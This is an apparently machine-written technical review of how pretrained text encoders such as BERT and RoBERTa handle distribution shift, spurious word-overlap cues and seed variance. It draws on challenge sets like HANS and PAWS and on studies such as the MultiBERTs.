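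Many of the ordinary OOD tests were easy. On 14 pairings, at least one model scored above 90% on ID text and lost no more than 3 points on the new text. In most of these, a small model was enough. Losses were larger on most tests of paraphrase detection and of checking claims against evidence. A small encoder may therefore be adequate for one shift and fail badly on another, even when its ID accuracy is high in both cases.

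Challenge sets gave similarly mixed results. Gupta and colleagues recorded the best score on each set among models with at least 85% ID accuracy. Sentiment classifiers held up well, scoring up to 94.5% on film reviews that people had edited to reverse the sentiment. On ANLI, the adversarial NLI set, the best score from a model of any size in the study was 66.0% in the first round of collection and 49.6% in the third, although the same models scored about 92% on ID text.

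They also used CheckList, a method that tests one ability at a time with many short examples. Its 53 tests for QQP, the duplicate-question task, cover abilities such as handling negation, recognising synonyms and ignoring typos. All 19 models scored above 89% on QQP itself, but the lowest CheckList average was 51%, for the 125-million-weight OPT. Every model fell below 95% accuracy on more than half of the tests.

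Larger models generally did better on CheckList, but the gains levelled off well short of a perfect score. On several tests, accuracy fell by 10 points as model size increased. Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned two newer 13-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and TüLU-2, and neither improved on the 11-billion-parameter T5. Further scaling would probably not fix these failures by itself.

Two of their other tests provide less evidence about the effect of model size. In contrast sets, small edits to an example change its correct label, and a model succeeds only if it labels every version correctly. An 11-billion-parameter T5, trained further to follow instructions, still often failed. Gupta and colleagues did not run all 19 models on these sets, so their results can't show how consistency changes with size. They also tested adversarial edits and found that the usual way of counting successful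 attacks exaggerates how well the attacks work, so older comparisons of model sizes based on these attacks are hard to trust.

The study also does not isolate the effect of the pretraining objective. The RoBERTa, OPT and T5 models differ in their pretraining text as well as their training methods, and T5 had also trained on labelled tasks. Gupta and colleagues class both RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3 as MLM models, but DeBERTaV3's encoder was trained with RTD, so comparing models by these categories would mix the two objectives.

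### Distilled and compact encoders

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that distillation can preserve accuracy on familiar text while making a model less robust to unfamiliar text. They based this on a comparison of DistilBERT with the smaller version of BERT. When they trained both on CNN articles and tested them on the Daily Mail, DistilBERT's score fell by 10.2 points, from 45.0 to 34.8, while BERT's fell by 6.5.

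Most of this difference disappears after accounting for the Daily Mail's harder questions. A DistilBERT model trained and tested on the Daily Mail scored only 36.7, and training on CNN instead lowered that score by 1.9 points. The same change lowered BERT's score by 1.5 points. When the models were tested on CNN, training on the Daily Mail instead of CNN lowered DistilBERT's score by 1.1 points and BERT's by 1.4. Averaged over both directions, the shift lowered each model's score by about 1.5 points, so it harmed DistilBERT no more than BERT, even though DistilBERT was much less accurate and did especially poorly on the Daily Mail.

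Their other tests gave mixed results. When trained on MNLI's telephone transcripts and tested on letters, DistilBERT lost 1.9 points, while BERT gained 0.9. On restaurant reviews, DistilBERT averaged 91.6% accuracy on unfamiliar cuisines, about a point more than BERT and slightly more than its own average on the cuisine it had trained on. These differences are small and come from single training runs.

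In GLUE-X's broader comparison, DistilBERT averaged 80.2 on ID text and 61.9 on OOD text, while the smaller BERT averaged 82.1 and 64.1. The relative decline was 22.78% for DistilBERT and 21.91% for BERT. DistilBERT kept 97.7% of BERT's ID score but 96.6% of its OOD score, and it scored lower than BERT on the OOD sets for all eight tasks. Its average OOD score was 2.2 points lower, almost exactly what the trend across models predicts from its lower ID score. Distillation lowers scores on new text, but most of that loss is already visible in the ID results.

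The smallest ALBERT held up better than DistilBERT, though it has only 12 million weights to DistilBERT's 66 million. It averaged 82.6 on ID text and 65.3 on OOD text, a relative decline of 20.93%, and did better than the smaller BERT on all three measures. Yang and colleagues write that it also outperformed the larger BERT on OOD text, but in their results table the larger BERT scores 65.8.

One possible reason is depth, since a text goes through 12 layers in ALBERT, as in BERT, but only six in DistilBERT. For the same reason, a developer who needs fast answers would gain little by replacing BERT with ALBERT, while DistilBERT's extra speed may justify losing about 3 points of OOD accuracy. ALBERT's pretraining also included a sentence-order task, which may have contributed. Its lead over the smaller BERT comes mainly from RTE and STS-B, where the task is to judge how two sentences relate.

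Newer small encoders can outperform DistilBERT on ID text. The 68-million-weight Ettin encoder, pretrained on about 2 trillion tokens without distillation, scored 87.0% on MNLI, compared with 82.7% for DistilBERT and 85.4% for the smaller BERT in the same evaluation. At the next size down, the distilled encoder MiniLM scored 85.6% and Ettin 83.4%, but MiniLM has nearly twice as many weights outside its token table. Weller and colleagues did not test any of these small encoders on OOD text, so a developer who wants to replace DistilBERT would need to compare them on examples from the intended source.

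## Why do pretrained encoders still rely on spurious cues?

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the fine-tuning data but not in general. Pretrained encoders still rely on such cues because fine-tuning favours any feature that fits the labelled examples, including a cue that is right for nearly all of them. Pretraining can help an encoder learn from the few examples in which the cue is wrong, but if the fine-tuning data contain too few of those, a pretrained classifier can do as badly as one trained from scratch.

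### When every word matches

In natural language inference (NLI), researchers call the two sentences of a pair the premise and the hypothesis. Suppose the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". The hypothesis "The judge paid the actor" follows from it, but "The actor paid the judge" does not. A simple measure of word overlap is

overlap = (hypothesis words that also occur in the premise) / (all hypothesis words)

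Both hypotheses have an overlap of 5/5, so a classifier that predicts "follows" whenever the overlap is complete will be right about the first and wrong about the second. To tell them apart, a classifier has to use the word order and the passive verb to work out who paid whom.

Assuming that a hypothesis follows whenever all its words appear in the premise works well on MNLI, the usual training set. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found 2,158 training pairs with this complete overlap in which the hypothesis follows from the premise, and 261 in which it does not. The shortcut is right for 89% of these pairs, and getting all 261 wrong would lower accuracy on the 392,702 training examples by less than 0.1 percentage points. Even the 261 pairs are weak evidence against the shortcut, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks,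 as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier can handle those with a second shortcut, treating such a negation as a sign of contradiction.

McCoy and colleagues then built HANS, a challenge set of 30,000 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but the premise implies the hypothesis in only half the pairs. Some hypotheses rearrange words from the premise, as in the example above. Others copy consecutive words from it ("The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced") or a whole clause ("If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept").

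The smaller BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, labelled the hypothesis as following from the premise in most HANS pairs. When the premise was passive, it did so for every pair, including all those where the hypothesis did not follow. It did best on clauses introduced by words such as "if" and "unless", where it recognised about half of the hypotheses that did not follow. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowdworkers were about equally accurate whether or not the hypothesis followed, so word overlap does not seem to explain their mistakes.

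BERT probably encoded the grammatical information needed for HANS. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier research in which it did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. They also added 30,000 new HANS-like pairs to MNLI, and BERT fine-tuned on the combined data did very well on HANS.

Some of that improvement carried over to sentence types they left out of the added data. BERT's accuracy on hypotheses that swap the subject and object rose from 0% to 100% without any such examples. But when they left out passive premises whose hypotheses follow and kept those whose hypotheses do not, accuracy on the omitted kind fell from 100% to 0%. BERT had apparently replaced one shortcut with another, treating a passive premise as a sign that the hypothesis does not follow.

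*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) applies the same idea to paraphrases. It started from QQP, a set of question pairs from the website Quora. Only about 1,000 of those pairs contain exactly the same words, and 80% of these are paraphrases. A program swapped words or names of the same grammatical type, turning "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?". A language model filtered out unnatural sentences, and five people judged each remaining pair. In the version of PAWS built from QQP, only 31% of the pairs are paraphrases.

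### BERT and RoBERTa on the challenge sets

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on HANS. They also fine-tuned the models on QQP and tested them on PAWS. For comparison, they trained a network with the same architecture as the smaller BERT, starting from random weights. The table gives accuracy averaged over five random seeds.

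| Model | MNLI (ID) | HANS | QQP (ID) | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT architecture, no pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT, smaller | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT, larger | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

A program that always follows the overlap cue scores 50% on HANS but only about 31% on PAWS, where most pairs are not paraphrases. The unpretrained network scores the same as this program on HANS, and BERT scores close to it on PAWS, at 36.1%. Every model in the table did worse on PAWS than a program that always answers "not a paraphrase".

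Pretraining improved scores on HANS, and RoBERTa did better than BERT. But the overall scores overstate how well the models resist the spurious cue, because the cue gives the right answer for half of the HANS pairs. If the larger RoBERTa got nearly all of those right, its overall score of 77.1% means it got only about 54% of the misleading pairs right. By the same calculation, the smaller BERT got about 25% of them right. HANS scores also vary between seeds, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points for the smaller BERT.

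On PAWS, pretraining brought little or no benefit. The smaller BERT scored 4.5 points below the same architecture without pretraining, although it scored almost 8 points higher on QQP. Any explanation of the gains on HANS also has to account for the lack of similar gains on PAWS.

### Learning from a few hundred counterexamples

Tu and colleagues proposed that pretrained encoders do better on HANS because they generalise well from minority examples, the fine-tuning examples in which the cue points to the wrong label. They counted 727 such examples in MNLI, only 0.2% of the training set, in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the hypothesis does not follow. McCoy and colleagues found 261, perhaps because the two groups matched words differently.

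To test the idea, Tu and colleagues took the MNLI pairs whose hypothesis does not follow from the premise and ranked them by how much the two overlap. They removed increasing numbers of these pairs, starting with the highest overlap, and fine-tuned the encoders again. As a control, they removed the same numbers of examples at random.

Removing training pairs at random did not change accuracy on HANS, but removing the high-overlap pairs lowered it sharply. With 6.4% of the data removed, most of the pretrained encoders scored close to 50%, no better than a network without pretraining. The larger RoBERTa did slightly better than the others. If the 6.4% refers to the whole training set, as the axis of the paper's graph suggests, it is about 25,000 pairs. The removed pairs would then include many with only partial overlap, so the encoders may have been learning from those as well as from the 727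 pairs.

The scores on the different parts of HANS fit this explanation. In 85% of the 727 minority examples, the hypothesis rearranges the words of the premise, and the smaller BERT scored 75.8% on HANS pairs of that kind. MNLI has few counterexamples in which the hypothesis copies a clause or some other stretch of the premise, and the same model scored 59.1% on copied clauses and 52.7% on other copied stretches. The smaller RoBERTa's scores followed the same order, at 88.5%, 70.0% and 63.9%.

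QQP contains even fewer minority examples, 247 among 364,000 pairs, and they seem to be harder to learn from. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned encoders directly on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set. Accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, while accuracy on PAWS rose slowly to around 90%. HANS sentences come from a small number of templates and average 9 words, whereas PAWS sentences average 21 words and have more complicated grammar. Zhang and colleagues had already found that adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to QQP raised BERT's PAWS accuracy from 33% to 85%. BERT can therefore learn from such examples, but it needs more of them than QQP contains.

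Minority examples also take longer to learn. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. A developer who ends fine-tuning when ID accuracy levels off may therefore stop before the encoder has learned much from the minority examples.

Tu and colleagues also tried multi-task learning, in which one encoder learns from several datasets at once, with a separate classification layer for each. When MNLI was the main task, they added QQP, PAWS and another NLI dataset, SNLI. When QQP was the main task, they added MNLI, SNLI and HANS.

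| Encoder and training | MNLI (ID) | HANS | QQP (ID) | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller, one task | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT, smaller, several tasks | 83.7 | 68.2 | 91.3 | 45.9 |
| RoBERTa, smaller, one task | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa, smaller, several tasks | 86.4 | 72.8 | 91.7 | 51.7 |

Multi-task learning raised accuracy on PAWS by more than 9 points for both BERT and RoBERTa. On HANS it helped only BERT, possibly because RoBERTa had already learned most of what it could from MNLI's minority examples. MNLI accuracy fell by about a point.

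The added datasets seem to have improved BERT's PAWS score by helping the encoder learn from counterexamples that were already in QQP. Removing 228 of these minority examples from QQP lowered the score from 45.9% to 38.2%, while removing 228 random examples lowered it to 44.3%. Fewer than one in a thousand QQP pairs thus accounted for most of the benefit. Leaving out HANS, one of the added datasets, lowered the score by only 0.6 points, even though HANS penalises reliance on word overlap.

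### Which feature does fine-tuning select?

Without the counterexamples, a rule based on word overlap and a rule based on meaning fit the training set equally well. The labels can't determine which rule the classifier learns, so that depends on the network and its initial weights. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang et al., 2020) studied how pretraining affects which rule the classifier learns.

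Warstadt et al. (2020) pretrained RoBERTa models on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words from Wikipedia and books. They also tested the released RoBERTa-base, which they estimated was pretrained on 30 billion words. Each of their 20 sentence-classification tasks paired one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. For example, the linguistic feature might be whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the surface feature whether the sentence contains the word "the".

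The main verb ends in "-ing" in "Cats who eat mice are purring" but not in "Cats who are eating mice purr", so a classifier needs to analyse the sentence's grammar to find this linguistic feature, but not to find the surface feature, the word "the". The two features always occurred together in the training data and never in the test data, where the correct label followed the linguistic feature. A classifier's score was the correlation between its predictions and these labels, so +1 means it always used the linguistic feature and −1 means it always used the surface feature.

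Warstadt and colleagues first checked that the models could learn each linguistic and surface feature on its own. Most could, even after little pretraining, although models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words failed on two of the linguistic features. But when both a linguistic and a surface feature fitted the training data, every model pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly used the surface feature. Only the released RoBERTa regularly used the linguistic feature, and it still often chose the surface one. The encoders therefore learned to represent grammar long before they tended to use it in fine-tuning.

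The researchers then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data with counterexamples, in which the surface feature gave the wrong label. These played the same role as the minority examples in MNLI. The models pretrained on 1 billion words needed between 0.1% and 0.3% counterexamples to switch to the linguistic feature, and those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%. The models pretrained on 1 million words never switched completely. In one task, the released RoBERTa needed only 10 counterexamples among 10,000 sentences. This supports the account by Tu and colleagues, since classifiers with more pretraining needed fewer counterexamples.

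The models often relied on capitalisation but seldom on sentence length, so encoders do not always use the cues that people find simple. The released RoBERTa's stronger tendency to use grammar may not be due to the amount of training text alone, because it also differed from the other models in its training settings and the kinds of text it had seen.

Lovering and colleagues (2021) offered a more general account. According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), they found that a feature's influence on a classifier's decisions can be predicted from how extractable the feature is after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide about which feature to use. They measured extractability with probes, small classifiers trained to predict a feature from an encoder's vectors, according to *Measuring Inductive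 Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023). A feature is more extractable if a probe needs fewer examples to predict it or if a simpler probe can predict it.

If word overlap is easy to extract and grammatical roles are harder, the classifier will tend to use overlap until it has seen enough examples where overlap points to the wrong label. Pretraining that makes grammatical roles easier to extract reduces how many such examples it needs. This could also explain why Warstadt and colleagues' smaller models could learn a linguistic feature on its own but did not use it when a surface feature was available. Their check showed that the models could learn each feature from thousands of examples, but not that the two were equally easy to learn.

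*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes similar findings from earlier image research. When two features were equally predictive, networks usually favoured the one that was easier to read from the vectors they produced before training. Some networks even relied on a less predictive feature because its relationship to the label was simpler.

Pretraining can also make a spurious cue easier to extract, so more pretraining does not always help. *Think Twice* (2023) compared how much question-answering models relied on several known cues. Larger models and those pretrained on more data usually relied less on these cues, but the larger RoBERTa and the 110-million-parameter ELECTRA were exceptions for a cue based on answer length.

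### Failed extrapolation and biased data

A classifier can fail on shifted data because the text contains something new, or because a pattern in the fine-tuning data no longer holds. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) argued in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* that pretraining can help with the first problem, extrapolation, but not with the second, which comes from bias in the fine-tuning data. They call a shift "out-of-support" if it includes inputs that could not reasonably have come from the fine-tuning distribution, and "in-support" if it only changes how often familiar inputs occur.

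A logistic regression with two features illustrates the argument. Suppose a classifier gives a review the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts "positive" if the score is above zero. The feature x₁ is 1 if the review names a famous director and −1 if it does not. The feature x₂ is 1 for a smiling emoji, −1 for a frowning one and 0 if there is no emoji. The label y is 1 for positive and −1 for negative, and the loss is

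L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−y(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)))

Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, changes weight j in each step by

Δw_j = η Σ y x_j / (1 + exp(y(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)))

where η is a small positive number. If the fine-tuning reviews come from newspapers and contain no emoji, x₂ is 0 in every example. Every term in the sum for w₂ is then 0, and w₂ keeps its initial value however long training lasts.

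The weight w₁, by contrast, ends up at the same value wherever it starts. Suppose that 45 of the 50 reviews that name a famous director are positive and 45 of the 50 others are negative. The loss is lowest when the classifier gives a review that names a famous director a 90% probability of being positive, which means w₁ = log 9, or about 2.2. Fine-tuning moves w₁ to this value whether pretraining started it at −1 or at 5.

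If we now apply the classifier to newspaper reviews in which famous directors get good and bad reviews equally often, its accuracy on the reviews that name a famous director falls from 90% to 50%. This happens regardless of the initial weights, because w₁ is the only weight that affects the score. The shift is in-support, since the reviews contain nothing new.

Posts with emoji are an out-of-support shift, and here the initial weights do matter. If w₂ started at 0, a post with a smiling emoji and no famous director gets a score of −2.2, and the probability of "positive" is 0.10. If pretraining had set w₂ to 3, the score is 0.8 and the probability is 0.69. Pretraining can therefore correct the prediction even though no fine-tuning example contained an emoji.

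Cohen-Wang and colleagues proved a general version for any number of features. If the fine-tuning inputs vary only within some subspace, and the loss has a minimum, then the final weights are

ŵ = w* + (the part of w_init perpendicular to that subspace)

where w* depends only on the fine-tuning data and w_init are the initial weights. The theorem applies to a linear classifier with fixed features. Fine-tuning an encoder also changes the features themselves, and may stop long before the loss reaches a minimum, so for encoders the theorem suggests what to expect but does not prove it.

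The same algebra applies when two features always agree. Let x₁ now stand for word overlap and x₂ for the grammatical evidence that the hypothesis follows, and suppose x₁ = x₂ in every fine-tuning example. Both weights receive identical updates, so w₁ − w₂ never changes. When the features disagree in a test example, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the score is w₁ − w₂, so the initial weights alone determine whether the classifier follows the cue. Warstadt and colleagues' ambiguous tasks have this structure, and more pretraining shifted the choice towards grammar. Once the data include counterexamples, training can change the difference, and with enough counterexamples and training the initial weights no longer affect which feature the classifier follows.

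### Tests on images

Cohen-Wang and colleagues experimented only on images, not text. In their most controlled experiments, they altered ImageNet photographs to create two shifts of each kind and measured the effective robustness of fine-tuned pretrained networks relative to a baseline network trained from scratch.

| Training images | Test images | Type of shift | Effective robustness of pretrained networks |
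|---|---|---|---|
| Half have a colour tint specific to their class, the rest a random tint | All have a random tint | In-support | Close to zero |
| Some classes are rare and others common | The rare and common classes trade places | In-support | Close to zero |
| Untinted | Random tint | Out-of-support | Substantial |
| Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support | Substantial |

Real shifts usually combine both types, so the researchers trained a classifier to judge which images in three existing test sets could have come from ImageNet. In the test sets of sketches and of renditions such as paintings and cartoons, pretrained networks had much higher effective robustness on the images that looked unlike ImageNet. Few images in the comparison looked like ImageNet, only 162 of about 51,000 sketches, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for image difficulty. The third test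 set closely resembles ImageNet, and pretraining gave little effective robustness on any part of it.

Pretraining can also make extrapolation worse. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a network that was pretrained on ImageNet, which has a tennis ball class, and then fine-tuned on a dataset without that class. Tennis balls still strongly affected its predictions, whereas a network trained from scratch was not particularly sensitive to them. A text encoder could similarly apply an unhelpful association from its pretraining corpus to words that never appear in the fine-tuning data.

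### Do the image and text results conflict?

The HANS results seem at first to contradict the claim that pretraining does not help with biased data. MNLI contains hundreds of HANS-like pairs, so HANS looks like an in-support shift, yet pretraining raised the smaller BERT's HANS score by 12.6 points. Higher in-distribution accuracy does not obviously explain the gain. ESIM, an older network without pretraining, scored 10 points higher on MNLI than the unpretrained BERT architecture but about a point lower on HANS. Two models are too few to establish a baseline trend, but there is no sign in their scores that doing better on MNLI is enough to do better on HANS.

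Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider the study by Tu and colleagues consistent with their own. When counterexamples are very rare, an in-support shift is close to an out-of-support one, and pretraining can help the network extrapolate from the few it has seen. In their tint experiment, effective robustness stayed near zero at most levels of bias but rose when 90% of the training images had their class's tint. Fewer than 1% of MNLI examples are clear counterexamples to the overlap cue, so by their explanation, pretraining should help somewhat.

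The two papers still seem to disagree about extrapolation. Tu and colleagues write that pretraining does not let models extrapolate to unseen patterns, whereas Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude that it helps specifically with extrapolation. The two-feature model suggests how both can be right. If the cue and the grammatical feature agree in every fine-tuning example, the initial weights determine which one the classifier uses, and they may favour the cue. When Tu and colleagues removed the high-overlap counterexamples, most encoders relied on word overlap. In the image experiments, pretraining apparently gave the networks initial features that still worked under a new tint.

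This reconciliation makes the rule harder to test. Shifts can be more or less in-support, so a researcher could attribute almost any benefit from pretraining to fine-tuning data that covered the new inputs too thinly. A better test would fix the number of counterexamples to the spurious cue in advance and compare pretrained and unpretrained text classifiers at equal in-distribution accuracy. If the explanation is right, pretraining should help most when counterexamples are rare but present, and less when they are plentiful, because both classifiers can then learn from them.

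Both accounts imply that developers should look for biases in the labelled data instead of expecting a larger or better-pretrained encoder to overcome them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this approach by training networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. In the dataset, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so a network can use gender as a cue for hair colour. A pretrained network fine-tuned on the full dataset had little effective robustness. They then fine-tuned a pretrained network on just 64 photographs of women, half originals and half copies with the hair colour edited. This network was accurate and robust, and it generalised to men better than networks trained from scratch on the same kind of data.

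Text may require more examples than that, because a change in word order can alter a sentence's meaning in many ways, whereas the edited photographs left hair colour as the main difference between the classes. In the closest equivalent for word overlap, it took about 12,000 PAWS pairs added to QQP to raise BERT's accuracy to 85%.

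## How much depends on fine-tuning and the random seed?

The random seed affects accuracy on challenge sets much more than in-distribution (ID) accuracy. Two copies of the same encoder, fine-tuned on the same examples, can have almost the same ID accuracy and still differ by tens of points on a challenge set. Researchers therefore need to repeat fine-tuning with several seeds before they can attribute a difference between encoders to pretraining. The fine-tuning method also matters, although methods designed to improve robustness have brought only small gains for text classifiers.

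### What one score can show

Pretraining starts from random weights and goes through the text in random order. Fine-tuning then adds a random classification layer and shuffles the labelled examples. At both stages, a number called the seed determines the random choices, so the same recipe with a new seed produces a different network. The score of fine-tuning run f on an encoder from pretraining run p is

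s_pf = μ + a_p + b_pf

where μ is the recipe's average score, a_p is the effect of that pretraining run and b_pf is the effect of that fine-tuning run. A claim that one pretraining objective is better than another is a claim about μ. A researcher who downloads two encoders and fine-tunes each once gets two values of s, and can't tell how much of the difference comes from a and b. Repeating the fine-tuning averages out b but leaves a unchanged. Most published results on BERT share this limitation because they rely on a few released checkpoints (saved sets of weights).

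### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) measured the effect of fine-tuning alone. They fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights, varying only the initial weights of the classification layer and the order of the training examples. They tested all 100 classifiers on HANS, the challenge set for word overlap. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the HANS rows cover only pairs whose hypothesis does not follow from the premise.

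| Test | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 | below 0.5 |
| HANS, rearranged words | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| HANS, copied consecutive words | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| HANS, copied clauses | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

The MNLI scores lie within 1.2 points of each other, while scores on rearranged words differ by up to 50 points. On pairs that swap subject and object, one classifier got every pair wrong and another got 66% right. Sampling error can't explain these differences, because with 5,000 pairs and an accuracy of 28%, the standard error is only about 0.6 points.

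Accuracy varied much less on pairs with passive premises, where the best of the 100 classifiers reached only 4%. The average over all of HANS hides much of the variation, because pairs whose hypothesis rearranges words from the premise but does not follow from it make up only a sixth of the set. A rise from 5% to 55% on those pairs adds about 8 points to the overall score.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different solutions fit the training data equally well, so small random differences determine which one a run reaches. This is consistent with the evidence on spurious cues, since MNLI has so few counterexamples to the overlap shortcut that a classifier can ignore them with little penalty.

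### Runs that settle into different solutions

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, used the same 100 classifiers to check whether these solutions are really separate. They took two classifiers with weights θ_A and θ_B and built a series of networks between them:

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, for α from 0 to 1

If the loss on MNLI stays low all the way between the two classifiers, they lie in one basin, a connected region of good weights. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them. For example, if both classifiers have a loss of 0.45 and the network halfway between them has a loss of 0.60, the barrier is at least 0.15 high.

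Juneja and colleagues compared the five classifiers that did best on HANS's rearranged-word examples with the five that did worst. Pairs within either group were generally well connected, but pairs from different groups tended to have a barrier between them. When they sorted all 100 classifiers into two clusters using only the MNLI loss, a classifier's position relative to the clusters helped predict its HANS accuracy. They found similar clusters among classifiers fine-tuned on QQP, and these predicted accuracy on PAWS, the challenge set of scrambled paraphrases.

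*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes dividing classifiers by HANS accuracy as essentially equivalent to dividing them by basin. Juneja and colleagues make a weaker claim. They found that classifiers near the boundary between clusters behave partly like those on the other side, and that cluster membership explains only some of the spread. One cluster did better on rearranged words, but classifiers that did well on copied clauses tended to belong to the other.

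More training may not move a classifier out of the worse basin. In the QQP runs, classifiers near the boundary sometimes drifted towards the better cluster, but those near the centre of either cluster moved further in. A developer whose run lands in the worse basin may therefore do better to start again with a new seed than to continue training. Averaging the weights of several runs is also risky, because the average can fall on a barrier between the basins.

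### Repeating pretraining: the MultiBERTs

All of these classifiers started from one pretrained BERT. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained the smaller BERT 25 times on books and Wikipedia, changing only the initial weights and the order of the text. They fine-tuned each encoder five times on each GLUE task. Accuracy on the HANS pairs where the premise does not entail the hypothesis varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

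To separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning, Sellam and colleagues measured how often two classifiers gave the same answer. Some pairs shared a pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning, while others differed in both.

| Test | Agreement, same pretraining run | Agreement, different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.1% | 95.6% |
| MNLI | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS, hypothesis does not follow | 88.3% | 81.9% |

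Changing the pretraining seed raises disagreement between classifiers from 6.4% to 9.9% on MNLI and from 11.7% to 18.1% on HANS. Sellam and colleagues note that the seed makes a larger difference on HANS than on familiar text. This is true in percentage points (6.4 compared with 3.5), but the relative increase is about 55% on both tests. Classifiers that share an encoder already disagree more on HANS, and changing the encoder seems to multiply that disagreement by about the same factor as on MNLI.

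A test of gender bias separates out the effect of pretraining more clearly. It measures how strongly a system's choices about whom "he" or "she" refers to correlate with the real proportions of men and women in 60 occupations. Sellam and colleagues froze each encoder's weights and trained a small network on top of it five times. They averaged the correlation over the five runs for each encoder, and these averages had a standard deviation of 0.11 across encoders. If the pretraining run made no difference, that standard deviation would be only 0.05, so most of the variation came from pretraining.

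They then trained 25 networks on each of several encoders. The average correlation was 0.37 for one encoder and 0.57 for another, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.009), although both encoders came from the same recipe. A researcher with one encoder from each of two recipes could find a difference of this size and wrongly credit it to the recipe. Pretraining probably contributes less in ordinary fine-tuning, which also changes the encoder.

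BERT's released checkpoint may be unusual. It scored higher than all 25 new encoders on QQP and lower than them on SQuAD, the question-answering set. The new encoders had more training on full-length passages, so chance is not the only possible explanation.

Sellam and colleagues also introduced the Multi-Bootstrap, a method for calculating the uncertainty of such comparisons. It randomly samples both the pretraining runs and the test examples, with replacement, and recomputes the average score. Over many repetitions, the spread of these averages shows how much the result depends on the particular runs and examples.

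The sample of pretraining runs and the sample of test examples both add uncertainty to comparisons of pretraining methods. In one comparison of two methods for reducing gender bias, resampling only the pretraining runs gave a p-value of 0.005, but resampling the test examples as well gave 0.132. Treating the 60 occupations in the test as fixed would therefore have overstated the evidence for a difference.

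### Larger encoders can vary more

Model size can affect how much scores vary between fine-tuning runs, as well as the average score. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger one.

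Part of this variation comes from the particular test examples, since one of two equally accurate classifiers may happen to get more of them right. After removing that part, the paper estimates a standard deviation of 0.21 points for the smaller BERT and 2.08 for the larger one. Runs of the smaller BERT are therefore nearly equal in quality, while some runs of the larger one are actually worse than others. For the smaller BERT, the top 15% of runs by validation score were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set, so choosing the best run on validation data barely helps.

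These are in-distribution results, but they matter for comparisons of model size because a single unlucky run of a larger encoder could make size look useless or even harmful.

### How fine-tuning can damage good features

Even without an unlucky seed, ordinary fine-tuning may lose some of what pretraining provided. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to how the encoder and the classification layer change together.

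For example, suppose the correct score for a review is y = 2x₁ + 2x₂, where x₁ measures praise in critics' vocabulary and x₂ measures praise in ordinary viewers' vocabulary. Pretraining has produced a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. This is ideal because it weights both kinds of praise equally, as the correct score does. The classification layer multiplies the feature by a number v, which starts at 0.

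1. The fine-tuning data contain only critics' reviews, so x₂ = 0 in every example. To fit them, training has to make v × b₁ equal to 2.
2. The untrained classification layer gives large errors at first. Gradient descent reduces them by increasing v and b₁ together. With very small steps, b₁² − v² stays equal to 1, so training ends at v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60.
3. Because x₂ is always 0, b₂ receives no updates and stays at 1.
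4. On viewers' reviews, the classifier now gives each unit of x₂ a weight of v × b₂ = 1.25, when the correct weight is 2.

The classifier fits the critics' reviews perfectly but underestimates praise in viewers' reviews by more than a third. The classification layer has adapted to a feature that changed for one kind of review but not for the other. A lower learning rate would not help, since the calculation already assumes very small steps. Stopping early would not help either, because v rises from 0 to 1.25 and never comes close to 2.

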